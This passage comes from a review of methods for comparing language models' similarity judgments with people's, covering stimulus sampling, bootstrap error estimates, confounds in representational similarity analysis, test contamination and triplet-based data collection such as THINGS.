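which is always smaller than either test alone. If F1 is 8 and F2 is 5, both pass the usual threshold of about 4.1 for an experiment of this size, but minF′ is 40/13, or 3.1, and does not. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to estimate how often each test would report an effect that did not exist. In extreme cases, F1 and F2 gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. With the customary 5% threshold, that means a false alarm in at least half of all experiments. The combined test had its own cost, since it was very conservative when the words differed little from one another.

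Treating stimuli as fixed is not always an error, as *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* also notes. It is the right choice when the conclusion concerns only the stimuli used. A researcher who reports that GPT-4o's ratings of 67 particular words correlate at 0.740 with those of eight particular people has not generalized beyond those words and people, and so has not committed the fallacy. The problem arises when the researcher uses the same correlation as evidence about concepts in general.

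### A population that nobody can list

Yarkoni (2022), in *The generalizability crisis*, extended the complaint to psychology as a whole. He argues that researchers routinely treat participants as a random sample but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly intend to generalize over those too. Ignoring this variation can greatly inflate the false positive rate. It also leads researchers to draw sweeping verbal conclusions that have little connection to the quantities they estimated.

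His critics Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022) dispute that there is a population to sample, arguing in *There is no generalizability crisis* that the universe of operationalizations (all the concrete ways of measuring a concept) is impossible to define. The same is true of stimuli, since there is no complete list of concepts and no limit to the number of possible photographs of a dog. Without a list, nobody can draw a random sample, and it isn't clear what the average score over "all stimuli" would mean.

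If the population is undefined, a tester can't be expected to sample it at random, but a score on 67 words can't estimate the population's score either, so the general claim remains unsupported. A tester can also choose a narrower population that has been listed, such as the 5,553 English words in the Glasgow norms. A score on 67 words drawn at random from those norms would support an estimate for the other 5,486. Somebody still had to choose the words in the norms, so how well they represent other English words remains an open question. But others can now check which words the claim covers.

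*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), a commentary on Yarkoni's article, makes a different criticism. It argues that generalization comes from theories that explain what observations have in common, and that sampling many settings cannot replace such theories. On this view, a result about animals extends to tools if there is a good explanation of why a model should treat both the same way.

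For language models, one candidate explanation is that they learn relations from which words occur together in text. It predicts human-like ratings where ordinary text reflects the relation, and weaker ones where it does not. GloVe's high score within categories fits the first prediction, and the weaker results that Xu and colleagues found for bodily action fit the second. Testers can use this explanation to identify the untested stimuli most likely to break the pattern, which a larger sample of similar nouns would not help them do. But they can't rely on the explanation until they have tested it on those stimuli, so they still need to add items to the set.

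### Hand-picked stimuli and the 92 images

A stimulus set that wasn't drawn at random can still be fair if the reasons for choosing its items are unrelated to the score. In similarity testing, they are often related. Researchers choose words that every participant knows, and those words tend to be common in text, so models have had more opportunity to learn about them. A researcher's theory can also guide the choice. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, describe this in research on moral judgment, where researchers who think such judgments are intuitive tend to use simple, emotional scenarios, while those who think they rest on reasoning tend to use complex scenarios that set one value against another.

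The 92 cut-out pictures that supplied the grey-background images for Ogg and colleagues show how a convenient set can come to dominate a field. According to Grootswagers and Robinson, the set began as an improvement, because experimental designs had limited earlier sets more tightly. The 2008 comparison of monkey and human brains used it. An influential 2014 study, which combined two kinds of brain recording to track how people process objects in space and time, used the same pictures so that its results would be comparable. The recordings then became public, and other researchers used them to develop new analyses, choose between methods and compare brain data with other measurements. This reuse brought the number of publications to more than 35, a count that Grootswagers and Robinson took from citation lists and think is probably too low.

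Each of these decisions was reasonable, but as a result, many findings depend on pictures in which animacy and faces tend to occur together. If a new method finds a sharp boundary between animate and inanimate things in these data, it may have detected animacy or faces, and more work on the same pictures can't settle which. Some of the inanimate pictures also show scenes instead of objects, which is another difference between the two groups.

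Reusing the same recordings also risks overfitting. When dozens of teams analyse one dataset in different ways, and journals prefer positive results, some published findings will reflect chance features of that dataset. Grootswagers and Robinson blame the shortage of comparable datasets rather than open data, which they want more of. They suggest using existing recordings as a pilot for new experiments with new stimuli.

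They make an exception for benchmarking, as when computer vision researchers reuse ImageNet and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Even then, they advise against relying on the 92 images alone, because visual differences between the categories could make a new analysis look better than it is.

Their article is a commentary. It does not use other pictures to repeat any of the 35 studies, and it does not claim to refute them. Its best evidence that the pictures affected the findings is the comparison with studies that controlled for visual differences.

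### Different materials for the same question

Landy and colleagues measured directly how much results depend on the materials. They took five hypotheses about moral judgment, negotiation and implicit attitudes, each supported by one unpublished study. One was that a very high or low opening offer reduces the other side's trust. Another was that most people, when asked, report having automatic prejudices that they do not endorse. Fifteen research teams took part, and up to 13 designed materials for each hypothesis. No team saw the others' work, the original method or the direction of the original result.

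More than 15,000 people, in two separate samples, then each completed one randomly assigned version of each study. Because assignment was random, differences in results between versions could not come from differences between the people who took them. For four of the five hypotheses, materials from different teams produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the narrowest range of results, effects ran from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations, so some teams would have reported support for the hypothesis and others the opposite effect.

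The teams' skill explained almost none of this variation, which suggests that having the best designers make the materials would not have solved the problem. Other scientists who read only the sample size, methods and materials made predictions that correlated with the results, so the influence of the materials was partly predictable. Pooling the results from all the teams still allowed general conclusions, with overall support for two of the hypotheses and none for the other three.

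This is strong evidence that materials matter, but it is a poor guide to how much an alignment score would change. Effects near zero change sign easily, while a correlation of 0.74 is unlikely to turn negative on another list of familiar nouns. Each team also chose its own questions and response scales, not just its own items. A closer parallel is the picture experiment of Ogg and colleagues, in which GPT-4o scored about 0.06 higher on natural photographs than on cut-outs of the same objects. To estimate the change directly for words, several teams would need to compile lists independently and give them to the same models and people.

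### Why 2,211 ratings are not 2,211 facts

A researcher with only one list can still estimate how much the score would vary across other lists of the same kind. The standard formula for a correlation's confidence interval greatly underestimates this variation because it treats the 2,211 pairs formed from the 67 words as independent observations. For a correlation of 0.74, it gives a 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.76.

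The pairs are not independent, because each word belongs to 66 of them. Replacing "cow" with "violin" would change 66 distances, about 3% of the total. If a model interprets "seal" as a stamp when people think of the animal, that one misunderstanding distorts 66 ratings. The width of the interval therefore depends on what the researcher counts as one observation. If the sample were 67 independent observations, the same formula would give an interval from 0.61 to 0.83. Neither interval is correct, because a dissimilarity matrix contains more information than 67 independent observations and less than 2,211.

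Treating each row of the matrix as an observation does not fully solve the problem. *Trial-level Representational Similarity Analysis* proposes a method for brain data that calculates a separate correlation for each row and models the stimulus as a random effect. Its reviewers objected that the rows are not independent either, because in a symmetric matrix the distance between "cow" and "goat" appears in both words' rows. They saw no sign that this had increased false positives in the cases studied, but asked for a justification.

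### Resampling people and stimuli

A better solution is to resample whole stimuli. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, developed a way to do this for stimuli and people together, called the two-factor bootstrap. A bootstrap imitates repeating an experiment by drawing new samples from the data already collected. They designed it for brain recordings, but the reasoning also applies to ratings. With eight people and 67 words it works as follows:

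1. Draw eight people at random from the eight, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Recalculate the model's score. Repeat this many times and take the variance of the scores.
2. Return to the original eight people and draw 67 words in the same way. On average about 43 different words appear, some of them more than once. Build the new 67-by-67 table, leave out every cell that compares a word with a copy of itself, and recalculate the score. Repeat, and take the variance.
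3. Draw new people and new words together, repeat, and take the variance.
4. Combine the three variances to estimate how much the score would vary in a new experiment with new people and new words.

It might seem that the variance from the third step is already the answer. Schütt and colleagues showed that it is too large. The true variance has three parts: one from the choice of people (P), one from the choice of words (W), and one from noise (N), which includes the reactions of particular people to particular words. Resampling only the people gives P + N, because the noise comes along with the people. Resampling only the words gives W + N for the same reason. Resampling both gives P + W + 3N, which counts the noise three times. The correction is to double the sum of the first two variances and subtract the third:

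2[(P + N) + (W + N)] − (P + W + 3N) = P + W + N

Suppose that P is 0.0001, W is 0.0004 and N is 0.0002, so the true variance is 0.0007. The three bootstraps give 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0011, and the formula gives 2(0.0009) − 0.0011 = 0.0007, which matches the true variance. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the score. It is 0.026 after the correction, 0.033 with the third bootstrap alone, and only 0.017 if the researcher resamples people and treats the words as fixed.

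With real data the formula is approximate and can give unstable or even negative values. Schütt and colleagues therefore keep the estimate from falling below either of the one-factor variances or rising above the two-factor variance. They tested the method on simulated data with known answers and on subsets of real recordings from mice and people, and found that conclusions carried over correctly to the full data.

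Some models have adjustable parts, such as a network whose features the researcher weights to match human data. For these models, the researcher fits the weights on one set of people and stimuli, then calculates the score on different people and different stimuli. Without this separation, the most adjustable model has an unfair advantage.

The bootstrap treats the words on the list as a random sample, so it describes variation only among lists of the same kind. It replaces false precision with a realistic margin of error for similar words, but resampling Carlson's 67 words can't extend the results to other kinds of words, such as "violin" or "promise".

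### Confounds that look like agreement

Anyone who uses a margin of error also assumes that the score measures the right thing. Two systems can agree on a stimulus set while relying on different features if those features happen to vary together, a pattern called a confound. The table gives invented values, from 0 to 10, for the roundness and redness of six pictures.

| Picture | Roundness | Redness |
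|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 10 | 10 |
| Tomato | 9 | 9 |
| Pear | 4 | 3 |
| Banana | 0 | 0 |
| Green grape | 9 | 2 |
| Red chilli | 2 | 9 |

Suppose one system judges similarity only by roundness and another only by redness. Both put the six distances between the first four pictures in the same order, so their Spearman correlation is 1. If the grape and the chilli replace the tomato and the pear, the correlation falls to −0.03, even though the systems are the same. No amount of data from more people on the first set could have told them apart.

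In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) used simulations of image recognition to show that two systems can easily get high RSA scores against each other while classifying objects differently, if the images contain confounds of this kind. They wanted to explain why image-recognition networks score highly against the visual cortex but fail to reproduce the results of most psychological experiments on vision. They recommend manipulating images in theoretically motivated ways, such as separating colour from shape, as in the grape and chilli examples.

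A related criticism concerns Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks image-recognition networks partly by how well they predict brain activity. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, ran a controlled experiment on one of its datasets to find which visual features drove the predictions. They concluded that good predictions are not a good measure of alignment. Both papers deal with activations in vision, but the same reasoning applies to ratings of words. A person may rate two foods as similar because of how they taste, while a model may do so because they appear in the same recipes.

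RSA can also wrongly make similar systems look different. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks trained to output two features of varying difficulty. Two networks that both computed whether sums of inputs were odd or even looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a mathematical analysis of simple networks, RSA reliably reflected what the networks computed only when extra constraints forced each one into a single similarity structure. Otherwise, the scores varied even between networks that computed the same function.

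Not every high score comes from a confound. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares RSA with a measure that uses only the information relevant to a classification task. In a simulation, variation irrelevant to the task dominated the RSA score. On recordings from monkeys, however, the two measures were positively correlated. How misleading a score is depends on the stimuli and the systems, so a researcher has to look for plausible confounds in each stimulus set and add items that separate them from the property being tested.

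### Ranking models instead of estimating a level

Much of the argument weakens if the aim is only to learn which of two models agrees better with people. Suppose that one model scores 0.74 and another 0.59, and that a harder list would lower both by 0.10. The first list would overstate each model's score on the harder words but still give the right order and gap. Schütt and colleagues' method reflects this by estimating the variance of the difference between two models separately from the variance of each score. Variation shared by both models cancels in the difference, so a list too short to measure either score precisely may still be long enough to establish the order. For the same reason, the exception that Grootswagers and Robinson allow for benchmarking is sound in principle.

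The cancellation works only if changing the items affects both models in roughly the same way. That is plausible for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came from one company, but less so for systems that work as differently as GPT-4o and GloVe. For example, a list of 67 animals would have no pairs from different categories, and GloVe might well do better than GPT-4o on it.

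## Whether the model has already seen the test

Two models can also differ in whether their training data included the stimulus list. Language models are trained largely on text from the web, which also contains many published stimulus sets, sometimes with the human ratings. Contamination is the presence of test items, human answers or scoring rules in a model's training data. A model that has memorized people's ratings can score well without organizing concepts as people do, so its score is poor evidence of how it handles words outside the published list.

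### What a model may have seen

The training data can include a well-studied test's items, people's answers, the rules for scoring those answers, and papers that discuss the results.

Exposure to the items is usually harmless in a similarity test. Neither a model nor a person can judge how alike a cow and a goat are without having encountered both words, and ordinary text containing "cow" doesn't include a similarity rating that the model could repeat.

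Whether a model has already seen the items matters more when the score depends on how well it predicts a text. Psychologists use a model's surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, to predict how long people take to read that word. Larger models predict reading times worse than smaller ones, and some researchers suspected that the larger models had seen the passages in training. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) compared five collections of such passages with two training datasets and found relatively little overlap. A second study found the same disadvantage for larger models. If the suspicion had been right, contamination would have lowered the models' agreement with human reading times.

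Exposure to the human ratings is the serious problem for a similarity test, because the alignment score compares the model's output with those ratings. Suppose a model's own ratings correlate at r with people's, and it reproduces the published human rating for a proportion q of the pairs. If those pairs are typical and both sets of ratings have the same average and spread, the Pearson correlation becomes q + (1 − q)r. A model with an r of 0.60 that reproduces a quarter of the human ratings would score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60, or 0.70. That gain is as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GloVe on the 67 nouns.

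Models do not always score higher on test questions they have already seen. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared more than 20 models on clean and contaminated parts of several question-answering benchmarks, and separated questions that appeared online without their answers from those that appeared with them. Contamination did not consistently raise accuracy, though larger models seemed better able to benefit from it. The developers of the English and French models in *Gaperon* (2025) added complete benchmark test sets late in training, which changed the final scores substantially, but they think such intensive leakage is unlikely in practice.

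Having seen the scoring rules can help a model on a questionnaire, where responses earn points towards a trait, but not on a similarity test, which has no answer key.

A model can learn the expected pattern from papers about the results, even if its training data doesn't include the individual ratings. If it has learned from textbooks about the asymmetry Tversky found in ratings of countries, it could reproduce that asymmetry more reliably than the students in later experiments did, and its answers would then match published descriptions of the effect better than they match people's actual ratings.

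### Twenty-one models and four questionnaires

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) appears to give the most detailed measurement of contamination in psychological tests. It covers 21 models from six families and four questionnaires: the BFI-44 (44 items on personality), the PVQ-40 (40 on values), the MFQ (32 on moral views) and the SD-3 (24 on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy).

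Two of the researchers' five tests concerned the questionnaire's items. In one, they gave a model the questionnaire's name and an item's number and asked for the item's exact wording. They discarded refusals and measured how close the embedding of each remaining answer was to that of the real item. In the other, they hid an item's most informative word, such as "reserved," and asked the model to supply it.

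The next two tests concerned scoring. In the first, the model had to match each item to the trait it measures. The researchers graded the matches with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of items the model assigned to a trait that belong there, and recall (R), the share of the trait's items that the model found. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), averaged over the traits, and a perfect score is 1. In the second, the model had to state how many points each response option earns. Some items are reverse-coded, so strongly agreeing that one is reserved, for example, lowers a person's extraversion score.

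In the final test, the researchers named a target score for an item and asked for the response that would produce it. They ran every test three times and averaged the results.

| Test | Average of 21 models | Baseline | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing an item (similarity to the real wording) | 0.31 | 0.32, for a generic definition of the trait | 0.56 |
| Supplying the hidden word (share correct) | 0.39 | Unknown | 0.79 |
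| Matching items to traits (F1) | 0.94 | 0.20, for guessing among five traits | 1.00 |
| Scoring the response options (average error in points) | 0.44 | 1.60 or 1.94, for guessing on a five- or six-point scale | 0.01 |
| Hitting a target score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 1.73 or 2.17, for guessing on a five- or six-point scale | 0.10 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the models show contamination in items, scoring rules and the ability to reach a chosen score. The evidence for item contamination is weak on average. The models' attempts to reproduce an item were no closer to its real wording than a generic definition of the trait was, so a model could reach the average with only general information about each questionnaire's subject. Even the PVQ-40, one of the two questionnaires that the researchers single out as strongly contaminated, had an average similarity of 0.37, below the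 0.41 for its generic definitions.

GPT-5 is a clear exception. On the BFI-44, its similarity score was 0.67 and it supplied 84% of the hidden words. An automated grader rated its reproduced items 5.74 out of 6 for similarity in meaning. Exposure to the questionnaire is by far the most likely explanation. Some other high scores are less reliable because the models refused requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 on the MFQ, but it refused 96.9% of the requests, which leaves about three answers out of 96.

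The hidden-word test has no proper baseline because nobody knows how often an uncontaminated model would guess the word from the rest of the sentence. As a rough substitute, Han and colleagues use the scores at the bottom tenth of their 21 models. These scores range from 0.16 on the BFI-44 to 0.41 on the PVQ-40, and the researchers caution that even low-scoring models may be contaminated. Testing people who had never seen the questionnaires could provide a better comparison.

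The scoring results rule out guessing, but the model could have relied on either memory or comprehension. Anyone who knows what extraversion means can see that being reserved counts against it. The instructions also named the trait and told the model to apply reverse-coding where necessary. GPT-5-nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, produced text that matched the items less closely than the generic definitions did (0.28), yet it missed the target scores by only 0.10 points on average, the same as GPT-5. A model evidently does not need to recall the items to steer its score.

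The differences between questionnaires fit exposure somewhat better. The BFI and PVQ showed stronger signs of contamination than the MFQ and SD-3 on most of the tests, and their main papers had more citations (12,560 and 7,087, compared with 4,226 and 3,369). But four questionnaires are too few to establish a link between citations and contamination.

The ability to hit a target is a problem for testers whether it comes from memory or understanding, because a model that can tell what an item measures can give whatever answer suits the situation. Han and colleagues show that models can do this when told to, but not whether they do it unprompted. What a questionnaire score means for a model is a separate question.

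Another way to look for contamination is to reword a familiar item, though this doesn't help with single-word stimuli. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) tried this with the trolley problem, a well-known dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley to save several people at the cost of one. Models were asked to judge the morality of the choice, to make the choice themselves, and to make an equivalent choice about a crashing aeroplane. Most models' answers to the aeroplane version were inconsistent with their answers to the classic wording. Memorized answers could explain this, but so could general inconsistency, since many models also called diverting the trolley permissible and then declined to do it.

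### Published norms and word similarity

Tests that compare a model's answers with human answers need evidence about whether the model has already seen the human ones. Conde and colleagues compared models with the Glasgow and Lancaster norms, whose human ratings had been public for years. Contamination could have inflated the scores, but it doesn't readily explain why the models did better on the Glasgow scales than on the Lancaster sensory scales, since both sets were available.

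Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, gave GPT-4 six English datasets with nearly the same instructions as the human raters. On the two datasets of similarity ratings, GPT-4's Spearman correlation with people was 0.86 for SimLex999 (999 word pairs) and 0.81 for SimVerb3500 (3,500 verb pairs). Both datasets were public long before GPT-4, so Trott looked for evidence that GPT-4 was not repeating their ratings.

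The cleanest check used ratings of iconicity, the degree to which a word sounds like what it means, as "slurp" does. The ratings came from *Iconicity ratings for 14,000+ English words* (Winter, Lupyan and colleagues, 2023). The journal accepted the article on 22 March 2023 and put it online on 20 April, and Trott reports that the ratings came out after GPT-4's training. GPT-4's ratings still correlated with them at 0.59, at least as well as the average human rater's did with those of the other raters. Older iconicity ratings existed for some of the same words, but GPT-4 is unlikely to have matched the new ratings this well by repeating the older ones, whose Pearson correlation with the new ratings is only 0.48 to 0.55, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4.

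This check does not cover the similarity ratings. The best evidence about those may be GPT-4's mistakes. On SimVerb3500, it rated opposites such as "win" and "defeat" as much more similar than people did. For the pairs the dataset labels as antonyms, the average difference was 2.53 points. A model reproducing the published ratings would not make that error, though GPT-4 could still have memorized some of the other pairs.

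Trott also used a detection method and found no sign of contamination. *LLMs in the Loop* (2024) explains that one such method assumes a model trained on a dataset can complete a fragment of it word for word, or nearly so. The same study tested whether GPT-4-Turbo could name the source of sentences from three datasets used to train programs that find names in text. The model identified the source of 94% and 81% of the sentences from two well-known datasets, but only 4% from MasakhaNER 2.0, a less familiar one. Recognizing a dataset's sentences is weaker evidence of contamination than knowing its answers.

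A negative result is also hard to interpret with closed models. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) reports that these models have safeguards against reproducing training text verbatim, which can hide what they have memorized. In the questionnaire study, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 98.5% of requests to reproduce BFI-44 items, yet it supplied 73% of the hidden words.

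Word familiarity ratings raise the same doubt. *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* reports that GPT-4o's familiarity ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.87, about as well as different human datasets correlate with each other. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the human ratings were in the training data. One German project therefore uses two models with documented training data. The researchers first check that existing familiarity ratings are absent from that data, then ask the models for ratings and test whether these help predict how fast children read words. The project's published summary describes the design but gives no results.

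### When models learn from human ratings

Training on human answers can also improve a model's ratings of words that were not in the dataset. Researchers have shown this by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on chosen examples. In *To Words and Beyond* (2026), models' estimates of how memorable words are were essentially unrelated to human scores before fine-tuning, but accounted for 53% to 59% of the variation in those scores afterward. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2026), a practical guide by Conde, Grandury and colleagues, describes a similar result for the age at which people learn Spanish words. After fine-tuning on 2,000 human ratings, a model agreed with human ratings about as closely as sets of human ratings agree with each other, including on words outside those 2,000. Fine-tuning brought little improvement for English words. The guide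 suggests that models already handle English well, or that the English ratings were already in the training data.

De Deyne, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning large language models with human word associations for single-word semantic representation*, guarded against leakage. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the words that people say come to mind when they see a cue word, then tested it on cues they had held back and on new, unpublished human data. Fine-tuning typically moved people's most common response from the model's third choice to its first. The fine-tuned model also predicted human similarity ratings well, often better than its competitors. The researchers do not report results for the unpublished data separately, so the size of any drop in performance from published to unpublished answers is unknown.

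Whether this kind of learning counts as contamination depends on the claim. Success on new words supports the claim that a model now organizes concepts as people do, however the model learned. But it is doubtful evidence that ordinary text is enough to produce human-like organization when the model may have learned from ratings of other words.

### Object-similarity sets

There appears to be no published test of whether language models have memorized the human judgments for Carlson's 67 nouns or for THINGS. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports that the THINGS judgments came from 12,340 people. It is plausible that models have memorized these judgments, because researchers use them so widely.

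A model seems unlikely to have memorized millions of separate choices, especially if they are stored as coded data files and not as readable sentences. Papers that describe the general pattern of the choices are more likely to have influenced it. GPT-4o's errors on the 67 nouns are again evidence against recitation. It missed distinctions that people made between cross-category pairs, and its overall score was well below the estimated ceiling. These arguments are indirect and apply only to the models tested. A newer model that scored near the ceiling would need a direct check.

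### Remedies and what they cost

The most dependable remedy is to collect new ratings of new words. Having new people rate the old word pairs is not enough, because their average ratings will be much the same as the old ones, and a model that has memorized the old averages will match them too.

The cost of collecting single-word ratings is modest. The 2026 guide by Conde and colleagues recommends about 1,000 stimuli and reports that a participant gives roughly 1,000 ratings an hour, with most ratings reliable once 10 to 15 people have rated each item. That is 10 to 15 hours of work, or about $73 to $109 at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour that Trott uses, before replacing careless participants. Similarity ratings cost more because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of words. At the same pace, 10 to 15 people would need 22 to 33 hours in total to rate all the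 pairs from 67 words, and one person would need about 500 hours to rate all the pairs from 1,000 words.

New words can also be harder for reasons unrelated to contamination. *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor on Words* compared GPT-4's ratings of words unique to Singapore English with people's ratings. The correlations were positive, highest for pleasantness and lowest for humour, and they rose considerably when the instructions mentioned Singapore English. Models have seen less text containing such words, so a low score on them doesn't show that higher scores on standard norms came from leaked ratings.

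Keeping the human answers private protects a test for longer, because testing a closed model sends the items through the company's servers but doesn't have to send the answers. However, other researchers then can't verify the scores or reuse the data, so the test loses much of the advantage of a shared stimulus set. Using data published after a model's stated training cutoff avoids this problem, but outsiders can't confirm the cutoff date.

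When a model's training data is open, researchers can search it for the ratings. The guide recommends such models when they agree with people well enough, but notes that they still perform worse than commercial ones. The search results apply only to that model, and a search for exact text can miss a table stored in another format. Even a match may not show how much leakage affected the results. In *Gaperon*, the small open model OLMo-2-1B scored 4.3 points higher on test items that appeared word for word in its training data, but the researchers could not tell whether leakage fully explained the performance gaps they saw.

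Comparing a model's scores on old and new words would directly measure the effect of contamination, even for a closed model. For the 67 nouns, a tester could choose 67 new ones matched for category and frequency, collect fresh ratings of both lists from the same people, and score the model on each list relative to that list's noise ceiling. GloVe could serve as a control because it contains only word statistics and cannot recite a table of ratings. If both systems scored lower on the new list, the new words would probably be harder. If only the language model scored lower, memorized ratings would become a serious explanation for its score on the old list.

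## Collecting similarity judgments for larger stimulus sets

Collecting ratings for 67 new words is feasible, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so doubling a list roughly quadruples the work. The 1,854 objects in the THINGS database make 1,717,731 pairs, compared with 2,211 for the 67 nouns. At ten seconds a pair, one person would need about 4,800 hours to rate them all once, or more than two years of full-time work. Several people need to rate each pair to average out the differences between them, and five raters would need nearly 24,000 hours in total.

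Researchers avoid most of this work by collecting a fraction of the possible judgments and estimating the rest, or by replacing the human raters with something cheaper.

### Triplets instead of ratings

A set of n items has n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible triplets, or 1.06 billion for 1,854 objects, but researchers don't need to collect judgments for all of them, and each judgment is quick to make. Triplet judgments also don't require a rating scale, which helps because people use scales differently, as Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cat, Rat, Meow*.

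In the odd-one-out version, the third object supplies a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them as food when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine, since milk and wine are a more specific kind of food. Showing each pair with many different third objects averages over these contexts, which partly addresses Murphy and Medin's point that two things have no single degree of similarity. However, the third objects all come from the same database, which leaves out abstract things such as debts and promises.

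### Predicting the missing judgments

The 2019 paper also introduced sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), a statistical model that learns from judgments on a sample of triplets and predicts judgments on the others. SPoSE gives each object a weight on each dimension. The weights can't be negative and most are zero or close to it, so a dimension can usually be interpreted as a property that an object has to some degree or not at all. The table gives invented weights for four objects on three dimensions.

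| Object | Food | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wine | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights. It is 2 for tomato and milk, 2 for tomato and wine, 3 for milk and wine, and 0 for the table with any of the others. The probability that a person keeps objects i and j together and rejects k is

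P = e^s(i,j) / (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

When the third object is the table, the probability of keeping tomato and milk together is e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or 0.79. With wine it falls to e²/(e² + e² + e³), or 0.21. The similarity of tomato and milk is 2 in both cases, so the drop comes from the higher similarities of the other two pairs.

A computer finds the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them to make people's choices as probable as possible, while a penalty pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Using few dimensions leaves fewer values to estimate. With 66 dimensions, 1,854 objects have 122,364 weights, compared with 1.7 million distances between pairs. A choice about a tomato and milk helps to estimate the weights of both, which improves the predictions for every other pair that includes either.

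The reduction in judgments depends on the assumption that similarity comes only from shared features. SPoSE keeps the term for these features in Tversky's formula and drops the two terms for features that only one object has. The resulting similarities are always symmetric, so they can't represent a judgment that North Korea is more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

### How many triplets are enough

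A rough estimate of the number of choices needed to place n items in a space of d dimensions is n × d × log2(n). Finding one item's place along one dimension by repeatedly halving the list, as when looking up a name in a directory, takes about log2(n) comparisons, which is seven for 128 items. Placing all 128 items along 30 dimensions would therefore take about 7 × 30 × 128, or 26,880, choices.

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford and colleagues used this estimate to plan a large comparison of language models. They collected 35,000 choices from each model to allow for noise, about a tenth as many as the 341,376 possible triplets. The estimate comes from theoretical bounds, which are better for describing how the number of choices needed grows than for giving an exact number.

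For short lists, triplets do not reduce the number of judgments. The 128 items make 8,128 pairs, less than a third of the estimated 26,880 triplet choices. With 30 dimensions, the estimate falls below the number of pairs only when the list has more than about 550 items. For 1,854 objects and 66 dimensions, the estimate is about 1.33 million choices. A tester with a short list might still prefer triplets because they are quicker to judge and need no scale.

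### The THINGS judgments

Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019), in *THINGS*, compiled 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, with at least 12 photographs of each. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* later added similarity judgments, but these used only one photograph of each object, so they do not show how much a judgment depends on which photograph people see.

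More than 14,000 people made 5.5 million odd-one-out choices online. The researchers discarded 14.8% of the choices, mostly from people who answered too fast or too repetitively, or who gave inconsistent ages. That left 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people, covering about 0.44% of all possible triplets of objects. Each pair appeared in about eight of the remaining choices.

Participants earned $0.10 for every 20 choices, or about $27,600 in total. The median choice took 2.8 seconds, which suggests roughly 4,400 hours of work, close to the 4,800 hours needed to rate every pair once at ten seconds each. The triplets gave more information for about the same effort, since each pair appeared in several contexts and several people saw it.

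SPoSE reduced the choices to 66 dimensions and predicted 64.1% of choices it had not been fitted to. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and the noise ceiling was about 68%. An earlier fit to the first 1.46 million choices found only 49 dimensions but predicted choices just as well (64.6%). Tripling the data helped mainly with fine distinctions. Predictions improved for seven of eight existing datasets of ratings within a single category, such as animals or vehicles, with an average gain of 0.041 across all eight. The researchers concluded that collecting more judgments of this kind might not be worthwhile, and suggested studying individual differences, other senses and similarity within categories instead.

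Individual differences may account for much of what the 66 dimensions miss. The ceiling estimated from the same person's repeated answers to a triplet was 86.3%, compared with about 68% between people. The repeats came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so memory probably raised the first figure. Even so, some disagreement between people seems to reflect stable differences in judgment, which a single set of dimensions for everyone can't represent. A model's agreement with the THINGS dimensions therefore shows alignment with people as a group.

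### The same triplets for two models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 could not process images, so it received each object's name and a short definition. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an early Google model, received the photographs. The researchers then fitted SPoSE separately to each model's choices.

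| Measure | People | Gemini Pro Vision | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own held-out choices predicted | 64.1% | 63.4% | 56.7% |
| Noise ceiling for those choices | 67.2% | 73.8% | 65.1% |
| Predicted against measured similarity, 48 objects | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Objects sorted into the right one of 18 categories | 87.1% | 78.3% | 83.4% |
| Dimensions correlating above 0.4 with a human one | n/a | 42 of 66 | 31 of 66 |

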